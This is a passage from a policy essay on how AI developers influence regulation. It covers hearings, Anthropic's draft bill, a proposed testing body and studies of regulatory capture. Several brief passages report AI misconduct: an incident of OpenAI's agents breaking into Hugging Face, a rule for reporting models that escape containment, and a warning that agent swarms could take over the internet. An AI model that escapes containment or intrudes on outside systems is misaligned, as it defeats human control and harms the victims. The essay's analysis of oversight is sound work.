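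Leach marked passages of testimony, most of them about three lines long, and grouped them by theme. Leach also listed the witnesses by the interest they represented:

| Category | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 |
| Technology industry combined with academia or research | 3 |
| Formerly in the technology industry | 2 |
| Academia, with no industry tie listed | 4 |
| News media companies and associations | 3 |
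| Government | 1 |

The list of participants is more mixed than Leach suggests in writing that they "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry". Only eight of the 21 belonged to the industry alone, and three of those eight ran smaller companies and spoke only about deepfakes. Thirteen had a present or past tie to the industry, but they include critics such as Gary Marcus and the former OpenAI employee William Saunders. Leach also counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, which does not match the list.

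Leach classes no witness on the list as a current representative of civil society, though one academic also advised a Californian initiative on technology and democracy. No witness came from a trade union or consumer group, and the only government witness was New Hampshire's secretary of state.

Leach identifies three beliefs that industry witnesses often expressed and senators shared: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop its development, and American companies are building it in the national interest. Each belief makes some kinds of regulation seem more natural than others. If AI will cure cancer, rules that delay AI will lead to more deaths. If nobody can stop its development, lawmakers can only manage its effects. And if strict control is China's approach, lighter regulation seems more American. IBM's Christina Montgomery asked for "precision regulation" of particular uses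 rather than "regulating the technology itself".

One claim about AI's benefits became stronger between two hearings. At the first, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he hoped AI would help with climate change and cancer, but that current systems could not yet do so. At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without mentioning that limitation.

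Blumenthal also said he did not think a pause in AI development was going to happen. Two of the three witnesses that day, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed a public letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The committee had invited supporters of a pause, but its chair did not treat it as a real option.

The order of the quotations weakens Leach's argument that senators took these ideas from industry. In one pair of quotations, Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia said the same at the third. Senator Chris Coons contrasted American and Chinese values at the first hearing, but the witness who warned most directly against China's approach testified at the fifth. The senators may have picked up these ideas from companies elsewhere, but they did not get them from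 those witnesses.

The study can't show how common each belief was, because Leach gives representative examples rather than counts. Leach was also the only author, so readers can't tell whether a second person would have marked the same passages. Leach started from theories that predict industry influence, including Steven Lukes's idea that power can work by shaping what people think is in their interest and Langdon Winner's argument that common beliefs about technology affect how societies govern it. Someone who started with a different question might have found that danger was a shared theme too. Altman, for example, told senators that his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world".

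Strict rules also had support in these hearings. Altman proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models. In September 2023 Blumenthal and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published a framework that included licences. Congress did not enact it, but two leading members of the subcommittee clearly did not think American values ruled out strong regulation. A developer had also helped put licensing on the agenda, which people worried about weak rules might welcome.

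Leach has better evidence about the belief that nobody could slow AI down. That belief later weakened, partly because of developers. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the call, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Lawmakers who had dismissed academics' proposals for a slowdown now had to consider one that the companies supported.

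### Four rivals before a Commons committee

On 13 October 2026 the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade questioned Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta together. The news site Infobae reports that the committee had sent each company ten questions on 22 September. The questions covered compulsory safety tests, how much access Britain's AI Security Institute should have to models and training data, and whether directors who approve a release should be personally responsible for it. According to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*, the committee also wanted to discuss compulsory reports of serious incidents, such as deception by an AI system or a loss of human control, and asked for written answers before the hearing.

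The session had three panels. Former OpenAI and Anthropic employees first described the safety concerns that had led them to leave. Members then put this evidence to the four companies, before questioning the institute and senior officials, according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

The companies gave different answers when members asked about binding rules, as Infobae reports:

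| Company | Witness | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Liam Booth-Smith | Rules should be compulsory, because voluntary commitments are not enough |
| OpenAI | Tom Duff Gordon | Some elements should be compulsory, starting with incident reports |
| Google DeepMind | Owen Larter | The company's priority is to work on standards |
| Meta | Rob Sherman | Britain is not starting from a blank page, since it already has regulators for particular sectors |

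Two of these answers repeated earlier statements. OpenAI had already published a call for compulsory safety requirements, according to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*. Sherman had told another parliamentary committee in February that Britain's approach was "really thoughtful and sensible", according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*.

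Google DeepMind's answer was more informative. In a written comment, a company that dislikes a proposal can write about something else, and readers can't tell whether it objects, agrees or has no view. Larter had to answer a direct question on which two rivals had taken a position. Members learned that the company would not endorse a law when asked, though he did not reject one outright.

They could also compare his answer with what Google had said elsewhere. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’* (2026) reports that eight days earlier, Google's Alice Friend had told New York City Council that the company supported a "comprehensive" federal framework. The two positions may be consistent, since a federal framework could rest on standards or replace stricter state laws. But the difference gives lawmakers reason to ask which duties the framework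 should make compulsory.

Follow-up questions can also reveal the conditions attached to a promise. Members in London asked what the companies would do if British intelligence or the AI Security Institute warned that a model was dangerous. Duff Gordon said OpenAI could stop deploying or training it, and Booth-Smith said Anthropic would withdraw a model if the evidence was convincing. Both then explained that their companies do not always control a model that another company hosts, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*. A regulator could respond by requiring, for example, that hosting contracts let the developer shut a model down.

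The former employees, by contrast, described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial reasons for staff to keep quiet, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. In line with the theory of rival experts, such witnesses may reveal a weakness that every developer would rather hide. They can still be mistaken or out of date, so it helps to let the companies answer them on the same day.

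Hearings are less useful for checking technical claims. LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* reported that Duff Gordon told members OpenAI had cancelled the release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't refuse enough". A company loses something by cancelling a release, so this is better evidence of caution than a general assurance. But members had no way to check during the session how the model had performed, or whether OpenAI had released other models with similar faults. They would have learned more from a written submission with test results. The witnesses were also policy executives who had three weeks to prepare.

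The chair, Liam Byrne, told Wired that he wanted to expose the companies' differences and show that voluntary self-regulation could not be trusted, according to Infobae. His aim probably affected which questions members asked, though it does not make the answers less real. Four companies that disagree about the law might still agree on most safety tests, but a chair looking for division would have little reason to explore that agreement.

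Officials gave some of the most useful answers. Henry de Zoete, director of the AI Security Institute, said the institute could not stop a company from releasing a model that the institute considered dangerous. Cat Little, the most senior official in the Cabinet Office, agreed that the whole regime was voluntary for the moment. These statements meant that the existing system could not be defended on the grounds that the institute's early access to models amounted to a power to block them.

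The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (2026) published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November, five weeks after the hearing. The report lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of compulsory incident reports, independent checks on safety claims and any power to halt deployment. The committee wants a bill in the next session of Parliament and a new regulator, separate from the institute, that could pause risky training or forbid a release, the Society for Computers & Law explains. The committee had heard every developer promise not to release an unsafe model, but also that each company set its own safety threshold and judged for itself whether it had met it.

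OpenAI's request for compulsory incident reports matches one of these recommendations, but the committee had raised the subject in September, before OpenAI testified. The committee also recommended binding rules, despite Google DeepMind's and Meta's reluctance. Ministers can reject the recommendations, so the two companies may lose nothing.

Who attends a hearing can depend on whether the legislature can compel testimony, as well as on whom it invites. At the New York City hearing on 5 October, the same four companies testified under oath. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had agreed to come only after the council threatened to subpoena them. Ya Libnan reports that Elon Musk's SpaceXAI stayed away even after a subpoena. Testimony at such a hearing is therefore poor evidence that a company was eager to influence lawmakers.

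Menin asked the companies to commit to withholding any model that failed an internal test or an evaluation by outsiders they had not chosen. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer replied that the company would not release models it did not consider safe, according to ABC Color's *Las empresas de IA defienden sus controles de seguridad ante el Concejo* (2026). This is a different promise, because OpenAI would still decide whether a model was safe. The difference might have gone unnoticed in a written comment, but here readers can compare the answer with the question.

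Public questioning can also encourage lawmakers to overstate what witnesses have told them. Menin concluded that none of the companies could quantify the risk of a catastrophe. Friend had said the science was not yet rigorous enough for precise probabilities, but Anthropic's Logan Graham had said that his company publishes estimates of how likely it thinks certain threats are. Those estimates may be poor, and the next step would have been to ask how Anthropic made them.

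### The AI Action Plan

The White House's 2025 request for input on its AI Action Plan drew more than 8,000 submissions by the first official count, a much larger response than any hearing drew. The questions were open, so each company could choose which subjects to address. The table compares *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, with some of the requests that Lima-Strong summarised.

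| Request | Companies | The plan |
|---|---|---|
| Override state AI laws | OpenAI, Google | No override, but agencies should consider a state's AI rules when they award funds |
| Protect the use of copyrighted or publicly available material in training | OpenAI, Google | No recommendation on copyright |
| Test models for national security risks | Anthropic | The Commerce Department's AI centre should evaluate frontier models for such risks |
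| Expand export controls on computing resources | Anthropic | Stronger enforcement, including ways to check where advanced chips are |
| Build more energy supply | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | Faster permits and a larger electricity grid |

Anthropic's requests fit the plan best on these five subjects, but that doesn't show that Anthropic had the most influence. The table leaves out many requests, and another company's might fit best if a researcher chose five other subjects. The plan contains more than 90 recommended actions and the companies made many requests, so some would have matched even if no official had read the submissions.

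Other groups made some of the same requests. Lima-Strong reports that the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a non-profit research group, asked the government to fund the AI Safety Institute fully, and that the Center for Democracy and Technology wanted the federal standards agency to keep developing voluntary standards for managing AI risks. If the submissions led officials to support model testing, any of these groups could have influenced them. The energy proposals have an even simpler explanation, because President Trump had declared a national energy emergency in January 2025, before the request for information went out.

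The plan made no recommendation on copyright, and a researcher could count that as a success for either side. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had joined OpenAI and Google in asking for freedom to train on copyrighted work, while the News Media Alliance had argued that copyright law needed no revision. Digital Content Next, an association of online publishers, had asked the administration to let the courts settle the question, and it got roughly what it wanted. But developers had already trained their models and could continue to do so while the lawsuits went on.

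A rare, specific request that appears in a final policy would be better evidence of influence than a popular one. OpenAI, for example, proposed a "glide path" into government contracts for companies that took part in voluntary risk standards. If a final policy included the same unusual details, coincidence would be less likely, though officials might have suggested the idea to the company first. Drafts of the plan from before and after the March deadline would help more than the submissions alone, but the White House asked for ideas without publishing a draft.

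Company submissions also differed too much for "industry" to be a single category. The trade group USTelecom wanted the government to place "upfront obligations" on AI developers to promote transparency and reduce discrimination. Its members would use AI systems more than build frontier models, so stricter duties on developers could protect them from blame. Counting USTelecom as part of industry when measuring whether industry won would treat opposite requests as the same.

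### Meetings and calls

Outsiders can read the submissions to the Action Plan, but not what developers tell officials in private, as they often did in 2026. In June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, put two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls days after their launch. Anthropic switched both off worldwide and restored access two weeks later, after negotiations. According to TechCentral, Anthropic said these followed no rules, protocol or playbook. The public could not see what each side had conceded.

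Executive Order 14409, also of June 2026, raises the same difficulty for the review of models before release. The order is public, but there is no public record of the talks between companies and officials about it. A researcher would need an early draft and the companies' comments on it to find out whether developers weakened the review or only made it more practical.

AI company leaders gained more private access to politicians in the autumn. Fladgate reports that Trump and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, called them to a White House meeting after OpenAI cancelled its model at the end of September. In Britain, Prime Minister Andy Burnham spoke to Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on a Saturday. He asked both men what governments should be doing, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Within days, he proposed four international "guardrails"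 for AI.

Burnham also had a written briefing from the AI Security Institute, and he asked the institute to publish it. Readers can therefore compare the institute's advice with the guardrails, but they have only the government's short description of the calls. For example, one guardrail would let independent experts check how developers manage risks, but nobody outside the calls can tell whether Amodei and Hassabis argued for it, tried to narrow it or never discussed it.

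In private, a developer may tell a minister about a security flaw that it could not safely publish, and officials may speak more frankly about what they don't understand. These reasons justify keeping some details secret, but not hiding that a company asked for a particular rule. Officials could publish a list of the company's requests after each meeting and leave out the technical details.

### Hassabis's standards body

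About a month after the June export controls, Hassabis published a proposal for a US standards body that would test frontier models before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that brokers pay for and that polices them under government oversight. AI companies would fund the new body. Independent technical experts would form a majority of its board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. TechCentral gives the main steps:

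1. Developers would voluntarily share a model up to 30 days before release.
2. The body would test it for dangerous abilities in cyberattack, biology, and deception or independent action.
3. Once the tests had proved effective, the law could require every frontier model to pass before its release in the United States, wherever it came from.

Hassabis published the text after months of briefing the Trump administration, other company leaders and European officials. Within a day, the heads of three rival companies, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, had endorsed it or called it a good starting point. Some of them may have seen earlier versions and obtained changes. If so, they were endorsing a text they had helped negotiate, rather than independently judging a new idea.

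The public statements show one real disagreement. Both Amodei and Hassabis wanted models tested before release, but in June Amodei argued for a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with legal power from the start to block unsafe models. Hassabis proposed an industry-funded body that would begin without that power. This difference may help explain why, at the October hearing in London, Anthropic asked for binding rules while Google DeepMind talked about standards.

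Such a body could start work sooner than an agency that needs an act of Congress, and it could pay enough to attract good engineers. Developers would also get more warning from published tests than they got from the sudden order in June. Hassabis wanted the body to be operating by the end of 2026.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, doubted that the voluntary stage would achieve much. He said international standards bodies for banking and money laundering worked because countries and firms faced penalties for ignoring them. He also warned that if only the companies took part, the process would solve their problems and let governments look as if they were acting, according to TechCentral.

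Hassabis had an answer to the first point, since he expected the tests to become compulsory once they had proved effective. Much depends on who decides that they have. If the board decides, companies that dislike compulsory testing could argue for years that the tests need more work. Making passing a legal requirement from a fixed date, unless Congress votes otherwise, would remove that option. The funding is less worrying if every company must pay a set fee, because a developer could not then punish a strict body by withholding money.

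The proposal would also leave the government's export-control powers in place, so a model could pass every test and still face another sudden order. Developers who supported the plan to gain predictability would have reason to ask for limits on those powers, and the final terms would be worth checking for any such request.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's draft federal bill leaked to the press, giving outsiders a rare look at a text that a developer had meant for a few lawmakers. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, responded publicly that policymakers had wanted to see its published proposals as a bill, so it had sent the draft to a small number of congressional offices working on the subject. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the statement at length in the newsletter thezvi and answered it point by point.

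Cimino and Mowshowitz first disagreed about preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws such as California's. Cimino wrote that Congress should override state AI safety laws only if it adopted a very strong national standard. The draft left states in charge of child protection, whistleblower laws and ordinary liability, and required courts to resolve unclear cases in the states' favour. Mowshowitz replied that the draft was not a very strong standard and so did not meet Anthropic's own condition.

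Cimino agreed that Anthropic would revise this part to make it clearer that states could set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down. He also said some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any bill that did not restrict regulation. This is a plausible reason to include some preemption, but it means the draft partly reflected Anthropic's guess about what Congress would accept. Lawmakers who treated the draft as the company's view of what safety requires would have been misled.

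The second dispute was about blocking dangerous models. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would use an independent evaluator's assessment to ask a federal court to stop a model. Cimino wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency but also to guard against abuse of the power. Mowshowitz said the government should be able to stop the model first and argue in court afterwards, because some AI accidents could be irreversible.

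Whether the department can stop a model depends partly on the standard of proof. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model would help someone cause a catastrophe. If the department must show that a catastrophe is more likely than not, the court should refuse to stop the model, even though few people would accept a 20% chance of disaster. If the department needs only a reasonable suspicion, it can act, but an official could use a weak suspicion to punish a company the president dislikes. A short emergency order followed by a prompt hearing would reduce both dangers. Mowshowitz noted that workplace safety law already allows temporary orders without notice.

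He also objected that the developer would choose the evaluator, who might be the government's only source of information inside the company. If so, the developer would influence the evidence for any case brought against it. Cimino said Anthropic was still considering how to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which a company looks for a lenient evaluator.

Anthropic had copied its risk threshold from California law. Mowshowitz complained that an incident like the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would not count unless it caused 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The complaint is fair for duties that depend on the threshold, but it seems too broad for incident reports. According to Cimino, the draft separately required a report when a model escaped containment and gained access to outside systems, which appears to cover that break-in. Cimino still accepted that it was probably time to reconsider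 the threshold.

The draft was stricter than earlier proposals in at least one respect, because it would have let a court stop a developer from using a dangerous model internally as well as from releasing it. Mowshowitz called this a big improvement but judged the bill as a whole weaker than FRONTIER, an existing congressional proposal that it resembled. He could praise one clause and criticise another because the text was available, and a spokesperson's summary would not have given enough detail for that.

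The leak had some of the effects of a public comment period. Critics objected to particular clauses, and Anthropic explained its choices and promised revisions. But Anthropic, rather than a public body, decided which objections to answer, and it had no duty to publish the next version. If nobody had given the draft to the press, only the offices that received it could have asked for those changes.

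## Whether developers' input favours established companies: interviews and press studies

Critics accuse AI developers of weakening rules to save themselves money and trouble. Campaigners said, for example, that developers had weakened the EU's Code of Practice. Critics also accuse the leading companies of seeking strict rules because compliance would hurt their smaller rivals more. Critics of Anthropic's 2026 proposals said the company wanted to burden its rivals. People often call both behaviours capture, but the two charges need separate evidence.

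For the first charge, Carpenter's test requires evidence that the company deliberately got a rule weakened in a way that harmed the public. The second charge also requires proof of intent, but the researcher must also compare compliance costs for newcomers and established firms, and check whether the newcomers' models are dangerous enough to justify their costs. Evidence on whether fewer companies entered the market afterwards would also help.

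The same rule can reduce a developer's duties and increase those of smaller firms. This could happen if a developer persuaded lawmakers to move safety duties from companies that train models to businesses that build products with them, many of which are smaller. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to worry about such a shift. In its mathematical model, one company creates a general-purpose system and specialists then adapt it. A weak safety standard for the specialists alone can make the final product less safe, while suitable standards for both can improve safety and performance.

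Looser rules can favour large companies too. Tech Policy Press criticised a proposed EU exception that would let companies use sensitive personal data to train AI if they had "appropriate" safeguards. It argued that small firms would struggle to document such safeguards, while dominant companies could process the data at scale.

### What policy experts feared in 2024

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed experts including congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers. None of them worked at the time for a company developing general-purpose models. Most worried about weak rules or no rules, and some pointed to lobbying over the EU AI Act, where companies had sought a broad exemption for open-source models and a higher computing threshold.

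Established companies asked for exemptions, and so did a co-founder of the AI startup Mistral. Two experts separately mentioned that Cédric O, a former French minister, lobbied for a provision that would have exempted Mistral from some of the Act's requirements.

Only three of the 17 interviews mentioned companies using AI policy to affect competition. One expert said developers weren't yet trying to keep rivals out, because they had not turned their products into successful businesses. Another thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model cost a billion dollars. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise argues that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors, though they have often used existing rules to their advantage.

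The argument about undeveloped businesses is out of date because OpenAI and Anthropic now have customers and investors to protect. By September 2026, both had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. The argument about training costs is stronger. If training costs $1 billion and compliance costs $5 million, compliance will stop few companies that can afford the training.

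A former congressional staffer suggested that a large company may also support regulation to turn its existing practices into law, so that it has little more to spend while its competitors must catch up. California's SB 53 partly fits this description, since it made existing safety frameworks compulsory.

The interviews conflict with Tran and colleagues' findings on information capture less than they first appear to. The nine experts who named information management mostly meant that companies withheld important facts or publicised flattering ones. Only one discussed information overload, the mechanism Wagner feared.

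These counts don't measure how powerful each channel is. The interviewer gave experts a table of possible channels and asked which were most relevant, so an effective but secret channel could receive few mentions. The experts also disagreed about what regulation was for. They named 14 goals, and only preventing harm came up in more than seven interviews. Most of the experts did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI had already been captured, and Wei and colleagues warn readers not to conclude that it had.

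No expert interviewed thought companies were then trying to shape the institutions that would regulate them. That finding is out of date, because in 2026 Hassabis proposed a standards body and Anthropic drafted a bill. Neither proposal proves capture, but companies were by then trying to influence who would enforce the rules as well as what the rules required.

### Counting capture in news stories

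Press reports offer a larger sample than interviews. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) sorted companies' tactics into 27 "mechanisms of capture", from lobbying and bribery to exaggerating what AI can do. They found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news stories.

Of the stories, 75 came from Reuters and appeared around four events: the final negotiations on the EU AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The other 25 came from a collection that the researchers had built up while discussing the subject. The two samples gave very different results:

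| Mechanism or argument | Share of the 25 collected stories | Share of the 75 Reuters stories |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Officials moving to companies, or the reverse | 24% | 5% |
| "Regulation stifles innovation" | 24% | 13% |
| Complaints about red tape | 28% | 11% |

Researchers who save articles about regulatory capture will save many about lobbying, so the Reuters sample is a better guide to ordinary news coverage. It is still a poor guide to how often lobbying happens, because reporters never hear about most private meetings. Companies and governments were also arguing publicly about AI rules during all four events, so stories from quieter months might contain fewer or different instances.

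The most common category was influence over knowledge and public debate, which covers companies funding research and running publicity campaigns, and officials repeating industry arguments. The second most common was what Birhane and colleagues call "elusion of law", such as breaking or stretching existing laws on privacy, copyright, competition and labour. A company that breaks one of these laws has not necessarily influenced a new rule on frontier AI.

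The study gives little support to the claim that leading companies use regulation against rivals. One of its categories covers influence over the market, including the use of a dominant position to set standards, but none of the ten most common mechanisms falls into that category. Reporters may miss such tactics, however, because startups that never open do not get news coverage.

Deciding what counted as an instance of a mechanism was difficult. Two people read each story separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 stories, some of the same mechanisms for 44 and none of the same for 35. They discussed their differences and settled on a final list. In one case, a reader classed a partnership between Mistral and a German defence company as economic coercion of the government. The researchers dropped that label after deciding coercion required an explicit threat.

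A more basic problem is that the study has no standard for the public interest. One of its mechanisms, "playing victim", covers public complaints about unfair rules. Suppose a developer correctly complains that five states require it to run the same test five times. Officials ought to know that, and changing the rules could save money without making anyone less safe. A minister who repeats a company's argument may also have already believed it.

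Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, so their conclusion that policymakers should treat it as an emergency goes beyond their data. They also cite an earlier critique to say that the drafters weakened the EU's Code of Practice at each stage. That claim is too sweeping, because the final version probably restored a little protection against discrimination.

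### Safety research as a reason to wait

Companies may also use safety research to steer lawmakers. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that companies draw attention to their own model tests and then propose voluntary commitments based on the results. They argue that governments come to depend on companies for both the measurements and the standards. They build on the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between using technology to avoid a law and taking action to change it.

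Anthropic's 2024 response to SB 1047 said that the immaturity of AI testing was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". In 2023, OpenAI told US officials that they should help improve methods for measuring AI's risks and abilities. In Europe, Google argued that privacy-protecting technology would make it hard to show compliance with proposed requirements on training data. If lawmakers accepted that argument, a company's choice of technology could help excuse it from a legal duty.

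These examples show how companies argued, but not whether their arguments changed any law. The advice may also have been sound, since a law that requires an unreliable test could make people trust a dangerous model. Yew and Judge say that a technique can protect people and still help a company resist regulation.

A company's later actions are one way to judge its argument for waiting. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that by June 2026 Anthropic wanted compulsory outside tests and a government power to block dangerous models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said its model Claude Mythos Preview had shown that transparency rules were no longer enough. Anthropic was therefore not using immature tests as a permanent excuse, although it had benefited from lighter rules in the meantime. Other companies have a weaker record of supporting regulation.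 The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, points out that much of the industry fought even the narrow requirements of SB 1047.

### The dispute over pacing

In September 2026 Anthropic faced the opposite charge, that it wanted rules to be too strict. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which asked companies to improve their most capable models more slowly. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) describes the three parts of his plan:

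1. Frontier developers would give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic would start on its own, with desks, badges and laptops for them.
2. The US government could exempt companies from antitrust law so that they could coordinate on safety.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, so that Chinese companies did not speed up while American ones slowed down.

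Amodei's two main reasons were AI's growing ability to improve itself and the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He argued that even one or two extra years of safety work could greatly reduce the danger. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that leaders of rival developers endorsed versions of the idea within hours.

Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) called the plan a classic attempt to raise rivals' costs. If only Anthropic admits evaluators, it bears a cost that its competitors avoid, but a law requiring everyone to admit them would remove that disadvantage. The newspaper saw Anthropic as both parties in what the economist Bruce Yandle called "bootleggers and Baptists", an alliance between people who profit from a rule and people who want it for moral reasons.

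This argument does not distinguish selfish motives from sincere ones, because a company that believed in a safety measure would also want its competitors to adopt it. The argument also mainly concerns rivalry among a few very large companies, and making OpenAI bear the same costs as Anthropic does not keep a startup out of the market.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes a better argument, that a joint slowdown would let the leading companies save money without losing their positions. They spend heavily on new models partly because each fears the others will overtake it. Antitrust law exists partly to prevent agreements of this kind. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, had warned in June that antitrust law might prohibit a coordinated pause.

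Amodei had answered a similar accusation in August, after an investor criticised Anthropic on a podcast. In a post reproduced by The Code, he wrote that the company tries to make proposals that slow frontier developers and help smaller competitors. Anthropic's preferred version of pacing would restrict only the very best models, which a company trying to shut out challengers would be unlikely to propose. For example, a leader that is six months ahead might have to wait 75 days before using a new model to help build the next one. If a follower didn't have to wait, the lead could shrink to about three and a half months.

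Whether a law would favour established companies therefore depends largely on which companies it would cover. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Amodei proposed rules for developers at or near the frontier in a second essay on 30 November. Under his proposal, developers could not use a much more capable new model to help improve the next generation for 60 to 90 days. Even if this delay applied only to the leaders, companies just behind them might still have to pay for tests and admit evaluators.

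An agreement with China could also restrain some of the American companies' strongest challengers. A competing model was useful to Hugging Face, the victim of an AI accident in July. The American Conservative notes that the company used GLM, an open Chinese model, to analyse the attack because the safeguards on Anthropic's models blocked the work.

Anthropic has already postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work. These steps make it less likely that the essay was only publicity. But a company might accept a short delay in the hope of winning a law that would bind its rivals for years. Anthropic would be more convincing if it kept to its slower pace after Congress and its competitors had refused to follow.

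The case for pacing also depends on how dangerous faster development would be. Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months, but Il Foglio objected that he did not explain how he reached this forecast. A slowdown could benefit the public if he is right, even if it also made Anthropic richer, but if he is badly wrong, people would wait longer for useful models and might pay more for them.

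### Who the thresholds exempt

Amodei also defended Anthropic by pointing out that it had supported exemptions for small companies. He cited SB 53 as one example, though it still places some lighter duties on smaller frontier developers.

According to The Decoder, Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would cover only developers that trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and had either more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual spending on AI research. The spending test would bring in well-funded startups with few sales, which New York's revenue test leaves out. Anthropic also suggested reviewing the criteria at least once a year.

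Under these thresholds, the burden would fall on a company once it grew large enough to compete with the leaders. That makes it hard to argue, as The American Conservative does, that the rules would stop new companies from getting started. If compliance cost every covered company $5 million a year, it would take 1% of revenue at a company with $500 million in revenue, but 0.05% at one with $10 billion. A company just below the threshold might put off growing or sell itself to a larger rival.

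Delays could hurt a smaller company more than the cost of compliance staff. A company that spends $1 billion a year on research spends about $82 million in 30 days. If it had to wait that long for test results before releasing its only important product, it would need enough cash to cover its spending in the meantime, whereas Google could rely on its other businesses. Lawmakers could reduce this disadvantage by setting deadlines for the tests and introducing the duties gradually as a company grows.

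Thresholds based on money or computing power also miss some dangerous models. Mondaq explains that a cost threshold may direct attention to expensive models and away from cheaper ones with similar abilities. Yew and Judge cite research by Hooker on how developers might get around a computing threshold by using federated learning, which divides training among separate machines or organisations.

A threshold could instead depend on what a model can do, such as how well it finds weaknesses in software. Such a threshold would match the danger more closely, but a small company with a dangerous model would lose its exemption. Lawmakers therefore have to choose between protecting small developers and treating equally dangerous models alike. Public funding for small companies' tests would make that choice easier.

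### Remedies and the evidence for them

Most of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues doubted that transparency alone would do much to curb industry influence. One thought that publishing officials' meetings with lobbyists would help only slightly. European experience supports this doubt, since 77% of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry, even though the meetings were made public. Another expert was more hopeful and pointed to US disclosure laws for lobbyists and foreign agents, which officials enforce strictly.

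Disclosure takes little effort and helps outsiders investigate influence. Germany's lobby register, for example, helped them investigate influence on the EU's Code of Practice. Disclosing who funds outside evaluators would also be useful. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A contract that large would give Accenture a strong reason not to upset Anthropic.

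Governments could also pay public-interest groups to take part in consultations. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding and better access, and one of their experts stressed the importance of the period before officials write a first draft. Civil society groups in the EU's process were thinly staffed, which shows the need for such support. But the interviews and the press study do not test whether payment would change any rules. A government could test this by offering grants to a random half of the eligible groups in a consultation, then comparing how often it adopted each half's suggestions. However, funding would not give these groups access to unreleased models.

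In-house testing would give government officials the access they need to check developers' claims, and the theory of expert advice suggests that such checks would help. But testers may depend on the companies they test. The AI Now Institute saw the US AI Safety Institute's research agreements with developers as a sign that government was following industry's lead. A legal right to test models would make officials less dependent on companies' goodwill.

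It is less clear whether testers and regulators should work in the same agency. LawAI, a legal research group, says interest groups in Germany want a planned AI safety institute to be separate from regulators, and that the debate seems to be moving towards a purely scientific role. Separation may encourage companies to speak openly. It could also leave Germany with an institute that, like Britain's, can identify a dangerous model but not stop its release.

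California's working group is one encouraging example of an independent scientific panel, although SB 53 dropped the audits based on its report. Independence is also hard to guarantee. Interviewees in ten of the 17 interviews identified industry influence over academia as an important way to shape policy, and companies give many researchers money and computing power. Banning everyone with industry ties would exclude many people who understand frontier models. Panels could instead publish members' ties, keep members out of decisions about companies that fund them, and pay for their own computing.

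## How agencies and courts weigh expert submissions

Officials can ignore even an independent panel's advice unless the law gives them a reason to consider it. In the United States, that reason is strongest when an agency makes a binding rule, because the agency may later have to defend its reasoning in court.

### The duty to answer comments

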